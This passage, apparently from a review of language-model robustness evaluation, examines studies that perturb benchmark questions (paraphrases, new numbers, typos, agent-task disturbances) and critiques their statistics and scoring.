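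This result conflicts with Brittlebench less than it seems to. Among 34 models there are 561 pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.9 means that about 28 of them changed order, which would count as a changed ranking in Brittlebench. Lunardi and colleagues also compared the original ranking with one based on the median of 1,000 random mixtures of paraphrases and original questions, which removes much of the noise in a single run. Their models were also easy to rank, with average scores from 24% to 87%.

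The six models at the bottom have almost identical scores on every benchmark, so they probably always gave the same answer, which counts as perfect consistency. This would help explain why, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate, a result that puzzled Lunardi and colleagues.

The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues took it as a good sign that the number of distinct answers rose with the number of paraphrases, but adding a paraphrase can never lower that number, even if the paraphrase is unfaithful. They also told the paraphrasing model to complete sentence fragments, which could spoil HellaSwag items, where the tested model must choose the best continuation of an unfinished text.

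### Separating models that tie on clean questions

Altered prompts can separate models with nearly the same clean score. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 78.6% on clean questions and Qwen3 8B scores 78.5%. Claude leads by 4.4 points with typos and by 14.7 with quotation marks, but Qwen leads by 5.1 with runs of spaces. Some of these gaps may be due to missing answers.

Faithful paraphrases do less to separate strong models. In Faghih and colleagues' study, the five best models on GSM8K, which include GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B, score within 0.9 points of each other on the original questions and within 0.8 on the paraphrases. The share of questions on which each model gives both right and wrong answers ranges from 15.1% to 17.2%, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors. The smallest Qwen3 model does so on 47.6% of the questions, but its 62.7% accuracy on the originals already separates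 it from the top five.

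## Altered mathematics, code and agent tasks

Changing the numbers in a question makes a memorised answer wrong, just as the edits in a contrast set do. In mathematics and programming, a computer can work out the new answer, so nobody has to write or label the altered items by hand.

In one example question, a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A template replaces the four numbers with variables and stores the formula. For a 45-minute call at $0.70 a minute for the first 15 minutes and $0.40 a minute after that, the formula gives $22.50.

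A template like this can generate unlimited new items, but a lower score on them is harder to interpret than a lower score after a label-preserving edit. A typo leaves the required calculation unchanged, so it is the likely cause of any drop. New numbers can lower the score either because the model had memorised the old answer or because the new arithmetic is harder.

### New numbers in school mathematics

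In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The table gives some of the models' scores in percent, including those for two harder variants.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
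|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match patterns from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names. But the drops in the third column are mostly small, and GPT-4o shows almost none.

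(The table leaves out the base models because several of them have exactly the same altered scores as their instruction-tuned relatives. The base version of Llama 3 8B appears to gain 14 points from the new numbers, which is probably a copying error.)

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that nearly all the drops were statistically significant. Their test compared the 50 new scores with the original score and treated the original as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

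Another check is to treat the original questions as one more set drawn from the templates. Gemma's original score is then 2.6 standard deviations above the average of its 50 new scores, which would be unusual by chance. For Phi-3.5-mini the figure is 1.7, and for GPT-4o it is practically zero.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each model's answers:

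$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+bV+u_t.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, $b$ is the effect of the new versions, and $u_t$ is how easy template $t$ is for the model. To estimate the uncertainty in $b$, they resampled whole templates, because 50 versions of one question are not independent.

The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models, which is fewer than the original paper suggests but more than the one or so expected by chance. With 100 templates, the test could have missed real drops of a few points in the other twelve.

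Some of the effect comes from harder arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in the same range as in GSM8K, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new ones tend to be larger. They measured each question's load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so 8 and 5 give 1.6, while 80 and 50 give 3.6. They also tested the eight affected models with four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program and left the calculation to a computer. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of these prompts. Adjusting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

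The basic version of GSM-Symbolic could hardly separate the best models even in 2024. GPT-4o leads o1-preview by 2.2 points, which would be 4.6 standard errors if all 5,000 items were independent, but 0.6 if only the 100 templates were. The right figure is somewhere in between, and generating more versions of the same 100 questions would do little to separate the models.

Adding two conditions to each question, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, spreads the four OpenAI models' scores over 22 points. However, those questions take more steps to solve, so this variant measures how well a model handles longer problems.

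### The smaller kiwis

The largest drops came from adding a clause that Mirzadeh and colleagues considered irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Some of the errors are hard to excuse. One question gives the current prices of school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The models subtracted the donated items, but a person might too, because the question contains no other reason to mention them.

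Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these items, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write new, irrelevant clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which changes the score.

On the unfiltered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same drop as GPT-4o in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, the drops were zero to two points and not significant. A second check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% in the first check, and the outcome was the same.

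The faulty items probably caused most of the original drop, at least for GPT-4o, if the unreleased clauses resembled the new ones. The rerun used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which cannot have improved since, and its drop vanished too. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* instead presents the rerun results as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models.

The filter may have overcorrected. A similar model will also easily ignore a clause that GPT-5.5 labels irrelevant, such as the remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. The kiwi clause might not have passed the filter. Human readers could settle which clauses are fair. The sample of 117 items is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points.

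### Changing the method

Changing the numbers in a math problem usually doesn't change the method needed to solve it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates such small edits from edits that require a new method. In an invented example, the problem is to find the smallest value of $x^2-6x+11$, which is 2. Completing the square solves this problem and also works for $x^2-8x+11$, where the answer is −5. If the expression is changed to $x^4-4x+11$, the smallest value is 8, but completing the square no longer finds it directly.

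A model that has memorised a method rather than an answer should pass the first edit and fail the second. But the second edit usually makes the problem harder for everyone, so a drop in score alone can't show that a model relied on a memorised method. Better evidence would be written solutions that apply the old method where it doesn't fit, or lower scores on the edited problems than on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty.

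### ThinkBench

*ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the setting of existing questions without changing their answers. It uses questions from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. One language model moves each question to a new scenario sentence by sentence, and others check every step. For example, a problem about two real numbers becomes one about the growth rates of two plant species. Three further versions add typos, a random string of characters or a phrase such as "true is true".

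| Model | AIME 2024, original → altered, % | AIME 1983–2023, original → altered, % | GPQA Diamond, original → altered, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50.0 → 48.4 | 74.2 → 65.9 | 68.4 → 63.8 |
| o3-mini | 76.7 → 71.7 | 92.2 → 83.4 | 72.7 → 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 → 75.0 | 92.0 → 82.8 | 74.7 → 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 → 10.0 | 27.8 → 19.7 | 49.5 → 44.7 |

Huang and colleagues report the gaps as percentages of the original score. On the older AIME questions, GPT-4o loses 29% and o3-mini loses 9.5%, which makes GPT-4o look about three times as fragile, but o3-mini loses slightly more in points (8.8 against 8.1).

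Like Brittlebench's worst-edit figures, the altered score exaggerates the drops. For each question it averages the result on the new scenario with the worst result on the three attacked versions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}=\tfrac12\Bigl(\min_{j=1,2,3}\mathrm{Acc}(A_j)+\mathrm{Acc}(S)\Bigr).$$

Each model answered each version once, with some randomness in its sampling. If a model had an independent 92% chance of getting each version right and the edits had no effect, it would get all three attacked versions right only 78% of the time. Its altered score would then be 85%, a gap of 7.7% from chance alone. On the older questions, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have gaps of 9.5% and 10.0%. Real models' answers to easy questions vary less than this, so chance probably explains less than the full 7.7%, but a plain average over the versions would have avoided the problem.

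Huang and colleagues conclude that older AIME questions had leaked, because the gaps are larger there than on the 2024 questions. But the 2024 exam has only 30 questions, and the difference between the two gaps is less than one question for both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The original scores are somewhat better evidence of leakage, at least for o1-preview. It scored 24 points lower on the 2024 exam than on the older ones, a difference of 2.6 standard errors, while the median human score was about the same.

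Altering the questions does not help separate the top two models. On the older AIME questions, o3-mini leads DeepSeek-R1 by 0.2 points before the changes and 0.6 after. On GPQA Diamond the order reverses, but both differences are well within the margin of error for 198 questions.

### Predicting what a program does

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, used CruxEval, a set of short Python functions. The model sees a function and an input and has to predict the output. If a function adds the letter "a" to a text, the right output for "x9j" is "x9ja". Spiess and colleagues generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions and ran the functions to get the answers. Their measure of robustness is the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

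$$R_\Delta=\text{accuracy on altered inputs}-\text{accuracy on original inputs}.$$

They also report the share of functions for which a model gets every altered input right. The last row of the table comes from a second prompt with instructions to pay attention to data types and to report an error if the program would crash.

| Model | Original inputs, % | Altered inputs, % | $R_\Delta$ | All altered inputs right, % |
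|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | −0.18 | 82.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | +0.25 | 97.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | −19.52 | 56.14 |
| GPT-5.2, second prompt | 76.17 | 75.98 | −0.19 | 50.29 |

The other two commercial models did about as well on the new inputs as on the originals, and the 11 open models lost just over one point on average, so the new inputs are not noticeably harder. Something specific to GPT-5.2 must explain its drop. Spiess and colleagues call it brittleness, and suggest that GPT-5 Nano may do better because it is compressed and less prone to overfitting.

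The results with the second prompt cast doubt on this. That prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 23 points on the original inputs but by less than four on the altered ones, which eliminated the gap between them. GPT-5.2 also scored about 76% when Spiess and colleagues kept the original inputs but renamed the variables or rearranged the code. So it scored between 76% and 80% in every condition except the original one.

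A difference between the runs, such as the model version or the amount of reasoning, seems a more likely explanation than GPT-5.2 having memorised the published answers. If it had memorised them, it should have reproduced most of them under the second prompt too, since the functions and inputs were the same. Spiess and colleagues used each commercial model's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning. That could also explain why the small GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2. Repeating the original run would be an easy way to check whether the runs differed.

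Answer extraction is a weaker explanation. The scoring program was lenient, accepting a response if any output in it was correct. To be the cause, a format problem would also have to affect the altered inputs far more than the originals.

The instructions mattered for inputs that make a program crash. With the standard prompt, which asks for an output value and never mentions errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. Adding one instruction and an example raised these figures to 81%, 98% and 88%. Most of the original failures therefore did not come from misunderstanding the code.

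Scoring the inputs in groups, where a model must get every altered input for a function right, separates models much better than accuracy does. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 Nano by 2.3 points (three standard errors) on the original inputs, and by 14.4 points (about nine standard errors) on the grouped score. But Gemini 3 Pro already scores 97% on the grouped measure, which leaves little room to distinguish between better models.

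### Disturbing a scientific agent

An agent works through a task in many steps and reuses its earlier results, so one bad input can affect everything that follows. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SciARP, a benchmark published that September. SciARP splits 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of three to 13 turns. Each model did the task both undisturbed and with a disturbance at some turn, with every condition repeated three times.

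A task counts as solved only if the final answer matches the original solution and the reasoning is valid. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight models under some of the 13 disturbances.

| Disturbance | Example | Undisturbed, % | Disturbed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different term | "Nucleon number" for "mass number" | 88.9 | 83.6 |
| Missing condition | No reference value for dating a piece of wood | 86.8 | 65.4 |
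| False premise | The sign of a genetic effect has the opposite meaning | 93.9 | 68.4 |
| Corrupted data | A table gives the wrong class for a mutation | 93.9 | 49.5 |
| Unsupported causal claim | "What causal effect of the treatment does this demonstrate?" | 96.2 | 29.5 |
| Pressure from authority | Experts endorse a travel time to Mars twice the correct one | 89.1 | 35.8 |

Some disturbances are much fairer than others. Three of them change a term or a unit, which leaves the problem intact, and each lowers scores by about five points. The Mars task is also fair, because the agent has already calculated the right time and the experts offer no new evidence, so the 53-point drop there is a serious weakness.

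Removing a condition is different because the answer may depend on it. In the wood example, the sample's age depends on the decay rate of living wood, 15.3 decays a minute. Without that value, the agent assumed 15.0 and got 15,200 years instead of 15,400. It should have pointed out that the value was missing. But an agent that did so and declined to give an age would also fail under the stated rule, because it would not match the original answer. Similarly, an agent can recover from a corrupted table only if something else in the task contradicts the wrong entry.

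The scores for the unsupported causal claim suggest that the scoring may sometimes penalise good behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 solved only 28.6% of these tasks. The evaluators judged its reasoning valid on 91.5% of turns, almost the same as without the disturbance, but the share of turns on which it moved the task forward fell from 98% to 36%. This would be expected if the model correctly refused to state a causal effect and the evaluators counted the turn as incomplete.

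Claude Opus 5 and human annotators evaluated the results, and a result counted as correct only if both agreed. This probably widens the gaps between clean and disturbed tasks, since the evaluators are more likely to disagree about the disturbed ones. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the tested models, although the evaluators did not know which model had produced each answer.

SciARP separates strong models, and their order can change under disturbance. With a false premise, GPT-5.6's score fell from 96.4% to 65.4% and Claude Opus 5's from 89.1% to 72.2%, so GPT-5.6 went from seven points ahead to seven points behind. The gap with the false premise is 2.6 standard errors if this disturbance can be applied to all 620 tasks, and less if it can be applied only to some. Claude Opus 5 also lost less on average from disturbances to the problem statement, the evidence and the reasoning. GPT-5.6 lost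 slightly less from those that affect the conclusion (28.0 points against 29.4).

Of the errors that reached a later turn, 83% were still there at the end of the task. When a wrong citation caused a failure, the failure appeared at least two turns later in 74% of cases. A test that alters only the first prompt and checks only the final answer would miss where these failures start.

### How quickly rebuilt tests fill up

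*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' abilities. At least one model had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Passing 80% is a much looser criterion than saturation, because the best models may still be far apart in score. Developers also tend to drop a benchmark once their scores are high and switch to harder new ones, so the pattern partly reflects which tests they choose to report.

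By the 80% criterion, several of the rebuilt tests had little room left to separate models when they came out. GPT-4o scored 95% on the new versions of GSM8K questions in the paper that introduced them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored above 80% on ThinkBench's altered versions of the older AIME questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored above 99% on the altered CruxEval inputs. Changing the numbers or inputs keeps models from relying on memorised answers but does not make the test harder, so a model that reliably solves the original task will soon solve the altered one too.

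Scores on SciARP have more room to rise, though nobody knows how much. On tasks with a missing condition or corrupted data, even a perfect agent could not always reach the original answer. Scores on those tasks could therefore stay low long after models have stopped making the mistakes that SciARP is meant to catch.

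## Whether robustness comes with mastery of the task

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that once models master a task, they answer its questions consistently across different wordings. They suggest that robustness may therefore need less separate study, and that models are already reliable on older tasks. If they are right, a robustness suite built on an easy task should stop separating strong models even if nobody works on making them robust.

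### Twenty-four versions of each item

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB's film reviews and 92% on BoolQ to 45% on GPQA. Each model answered every item in 24 configurations, which combined the following settings:

- two phrasings of the instruction
- two or four worked examples
- no noise, tabs or similar characters in place of spaces, or random strings at the beginning and end of the prompt
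- two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

None of these changes rewords the film review or the question itself.

An item counts as consistent only if all 24 answers are the same:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[m(x_i^{1})=m(x_i^{2})=\dots=m(x_i^{24})\bigr],$$

where $m(x_i^{v})$ is the model's answer to version $v$ of item $i$. The answers need not be right. Across all pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and one more point of accuracy went with about one more point of consistency. On IMDB, the models' accuracy was 95–97% and their consistency 81–94%.

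The 92.4% comes largely from differences between datasets, since average accuracy varies by 52 points across datasets but by only two points among the models on IMDB. It is good evidence that models answer easy datasets more consistently than hard ones, but much weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on the same dataset is also the more consistent one.

### How far accuracy fixes consistency

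Accuracy and consistency are linked partly by arithmetic, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a chance baseline, in which a model with accuracy $a$ has an independent chance $a$ of getting each of an item's 24 versions right. The model then gets all 24 right with probability $a^{24}$. At 97% accuracy, about 48% of items would be consistent ($0.97^{24}=0.48$). The consistency observed on IMDB is far higher.

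The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it treats every item as equally hard. Suppose a model gets 94 of 100 reviews right every time and is right half the time on the other six. Its accuracy is 97%, and its consistency is 94%, which equals the highest consistency on IMDB. Beating the baseline therefore mainly shows that a model's errors cluster on certain items, as they would for almost any model.

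Accuracy also limits consistency, as it does for contrast sets. At accuracy $a$, the share of items a model answers correctly in all 24 versions is at most $a$ and at least $\max(0,\,1-24(1-a))$.

| Accuracy, % | Lowest possible share right in all 24 versions, % | Chance baseline, % | Highest possible share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 28 | 48 | 97 |
| 94 | 0 | 23 | 94 |
| 88 | 0 | 5 | 88 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 80 |

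Below about 96% accuracy, a model's accuracy alone does not guarantee any consistency above zero. The high consistency values on BoolQ and IMDB are therefore evidence about how errors are distributed.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa can remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the share of items with the same result (right or wrong) in two versions, and $P_e$ is the share expected if the results were independent. Kappa works worst for models that have mastered a task. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when both accuracies are 100% and zero when exactly one is. Just below 100%, it is very unstable. With 97% accuracy on both versions of 100 items, kappa is 0.66 if two results change and 0.31 if four do.

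### Two models one point apart

On BoolQ, two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differ by one point in accuracy but by 22 points in consistency (78% and 56%). The consistency gap is 3.4 standard errors, while the accuracy gap is well within the error for 100 items. On MMLU, the same models differ by six points in accuracy and 40 points in consistency, so the BoolQ result is unlikely to be due to chance.

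Both models answered BoolQ questions wrongly about 6% of the time, or roughly 144 times in 2,400. The smaller model spread its errors over more questions. Unless it got some questions wrong every time, it averaged about three wrong answers out of 24 on each of the 44 questions it answered inconsistently. A less accurate model can also be more consistent. Llama 4 Scout was only 88% accurate on BoolQ but about 75% consistent, judging by its published lead over the chance baseline.

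An old dataset can therefore still separate models when researchers score it differently. But this score may not measure only robustness to the prompt, because the models' outputs were partly random and the same prompt could have produced different answers on a second run. Both gpt-oss models are reasoning models, and writing out their reasoning gives them more chances to make a mistake. Running one unaltered prompt 24 times would show how much of the 22-point gap comes from randomness.

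Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also draw on ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables. Across its datasets, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.91, but it can disappear within a single dataset. On FinQA, which uses financial data, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). The correlation on FinQA is −0.11 with all 14 models and 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B. ToRR measures robustness by how much an item's score varies between versions, so an item that a model always gets wrong counts as perfectly robust.

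In the paraphrase test by Lunardi and colleagues, the smaller models that were more consistent were less accurate, but among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79. Consistency seems to rise with accuracy only once a model is reasonably good at the task.

### Rewording the questions themselves

Faghih and colleagues tested the claim harder by paraphrasing the questions, not just the instructions. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, but only 58.5% correctly in every version. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 32B scored 65.2% on the original questions and 44.1% across all versions. With reasoning, it scored 81.8% and 69.8%. Reasoning raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between the two scores from 21.1 to 12.0 points, as we would expect if robustness comes with mastery of the task.

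By contrast, reasoning left Qwen3 32B's accuracy at about 4% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. With reasoning, the model's original answer fell in a different category from the majority vote on 20.5% of questions, up from 15.0% without it. Reasoning can help a model work out an answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning cover different numbers of questions.

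Faulty paraphrases also make strong models look less stable than they are. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-5 check the GSM8K paraphrases as well, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. When a model makes few mistakes of its own, bad test items cause a larger share of its apparent failures.

### Typing errors and GPT-5.4

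The strongest evidence against the mastery account comes from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind PromptRobust. In a tenth of the words, they either replaced one letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapped it with the next letter. They tested GPT-5.4 on BoolQ, HellaSwag, GSM8K and PIQA (which tests common sense about physical objects), with reasoning switched off and with reasoning effort set to high.

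| Task | No reasoning, clean % | Wrong key, % | Swapped letters, % | Reasoning, clean % | Wrong key, % | Swapped letters, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it, although its scores on clean inputs were high in both modes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the drop larger, perhaps because early misreadings carry through a longer chain of steps.

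Each score comes from only 100 items, but the two average drops are about 4 and 6 standard errors, well outside sampling error. The difference between them is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the evidence that reasoning makes the drop larger is weak. Most of the difference comes from HellaSwag. Over the other three tasks it is less than two points, and on PIQA the reasoning mode lost less. A paired test might be more decisive, but it would require the answers to individual items.

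The size of the drops is also puzzling. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong keys lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, by one point each on BoolQ and GSM8K. GPT-5.4 lost 11 points on BoolQ and 4 on GSM8K without reasoning, and 19 and 9 with it. Brittlebench's typo edit damages about half of all words, yet it lowered GPT-5's score by only 9.3 points. It would be strange if GPT-5.4 were so much worse at reading misspelled words. Some of its replies may have lacked a readable answer, as happened in several of the studies above. Counting such replies would help show whether they explain the drops.

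### Broken word pieces

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how language models process text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces. A common word such as "melted" is often a single piece, but the misspelling "meltde" usually breaks into several rarer ones. Each layer of the model then computes attention, a set of weights that determine how much each piece draws on the pieces before it. The weights add up to one, so weight given to the pieces of misspelled words is unavailable for the rest of the question, an effect Zhu and colleagues call attention diversion. When swaps affected a tenth of the words, the pieces of misspelled words received 31% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B.

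Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" made prompts longer but barely changed accuracy, so length alone is not the problem. A more careful control, on 500 GSM8K questions, was less clear. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters. The two-point gap between padding and wrong keys is less than one standard error, and swapped letters lowered accuracy less than padding did.

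This control also conflicts with the main experiment, where swaps at the same rate lowered the same model's GSM8K score from 69.8% to 42.0%. The clean scores are nearly identical, so the two experiments must have differed in what they damaged or how they scored the answers. Until someone explains the difference, the control can't support the account.

An intervention inside the models gives better evidence. Zhu and colleagues ran four models on damaged GSM8K questions while substituting the attention pattern from the clean question, the word pieces from the clean question, or both. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

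$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{repaired}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

Directing more attention to a word does not help when the word itself is garbled. For Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the attention alone made matters worse (−41%), while restoring the pieces alone recovered 56% and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring attention alone was significantly harmful in three of the four models, and restoring both recovered 45–71% in three of the four.

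The amount of diverted attention doesn't predict the damage either. Less of Llama 3.1 8B's attention was diverted on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but its accuracy fell several times as much. A BoolQ passage usually contains other clues to the meaning of a garbled word, whereas a mathematics problem may give a crucial number only once.

### When a typo changes the sum

Damage to a number can change the question. Suppose a shop has 48 apples and sells 15, leaving 33. If swapping the digits turns 48 into 84, a model that reads the text perfectly will correctly answer 69 but be marked wrong, because the answer key still lists 33.

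Zhu and colleagues took 237 cases in which one of four open models had solved a clean GSM8K question, then swapped letters or digits in the question. When the swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. They acknowledge that a damaged number is still a valid number and that no repair program could recover the original. They treat this as a limit on repair, but it is also a fault in the test, because such an edit does not preserve the correct answer.

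The other 33% shows that small models do have trouble with misspelled words. For strong models, damaged numbers may explain most of the loss in mathematics. In a separate sample, Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on clean GSM8K questions, 93% with words replaced by sound-alikes, 91% with letter confusions typical of scanned text, 90% with wrong keys and 79% with swaps. The scanning errors broke up more words than the swaps did but lowered the score less. On BoolQ, where the answer seldom depends on a single number, none of these edits lowered the model's score.

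Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra harm from swaps to the unfamiliar pieces they create. A simpler explanation is that swapping two digits produces another plausible number, while other errors may leave numbers alone or make them visibly wrong. With GPT-5.4 too, swaps do more harm than wrong-key errors on GSM8K and less on the other tasks. Repeating the test with all digits left intact would distinguish the two explanations.

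### FLUKE's linguistic edits

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, checked more carefully that altered items still had the right labels. GPT-4o wrote small edits of up to 17 kinds, from spelling and punctuation to passive voice, negation, casual style and Singaporean English. A program discarded edits that changed too much text. For the classification tasks, four annotators per item checked that the edit was fluent and of the intended kind, then labelled the edited text without seeing the original label. For the generation tasks, the researchers checked the answers themselves. This left about 100 items for each kind of edit and task.

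The six tasks were sentiment analysis, coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to), named entity recognition (finding and classifying names), detecting contradictions in dialogue, GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as using two bullet points. The measure is the average change in correctness:

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|,$$

where $o_i$ and $m_i$ are the scores on the original and edited item. A lower $U$ means a more stable model. The table shows averages over all edits for four of the tasks.

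| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Coreference | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| GSM8K | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models, were the most stable on GSM8K but the least stable on named entities. Otmakhova and colleagues also found them less stable than the other large models at detecting contradictions in dialogue. On named entities, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a fine-tuned BERT, which scored 7.4.

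The entity result may have little to do with the edits. DeepSeek-R1's $U$ was at least 8 for every kind of edit, even trivial ones, and GPT-5's was at least 6, while Llama's fell as low as 1. If the reasoning models marked slightly different names each time they processed the same text, their $U$ would likely stay high even for trivial edits. A second run on the unedited sentences would measure this variation, which $U$ does not subtract.

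$U$ also counts improvements as instability. Replacing names with ones from regions that are rare in training data gave entity scores of 22 to 29, among the highest for any edit. In most of those cases, the new names were easier for the models to find. The models' answers therefore depend on the choice of names, but a user would hardly call an improvement a failure.

Negation caused the most trouble on GSM8K and IFEval. On GSM8K, $U$ was 7 for GPT-5 and 15 for GPT-4o. Many of these edits change the correct answer, as in a contrast set. Otmakhova and colleagues see signs of memorisation in these results, but an added negation can also make a problem harder.

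In FLUKE, spelling edits to GSM8K problems changed the result on only 1% of items for GPT-5 and on none for DeepSeek-R1, compared with a loss of 4 to 23 points in GPT-5.4's tests. FLUKE's edits were lighter than damaging a tenth of the words, which puts about five errors into a 50-word problem. FLUKE also removed problems that the edits made unsolvable and corrected the answer wherever an edit changed it.

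### Where the results still conflict

Much of the conflict over typing errors disappears when studies on both sides test the same model. Mistyped letters lowered the BoolQ scores of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 7 to 12 points, which seems to contradict the mastery account. But Llama 3.3 70B, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested, scored 88% on clean BoolQ questions and 89% on questions with damaged words. In FLUKE, the average $U$ on GSM8K was 10.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 4.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The 405-billion-parameter version was no better, at 5.5, and negation remained a problem at every size.

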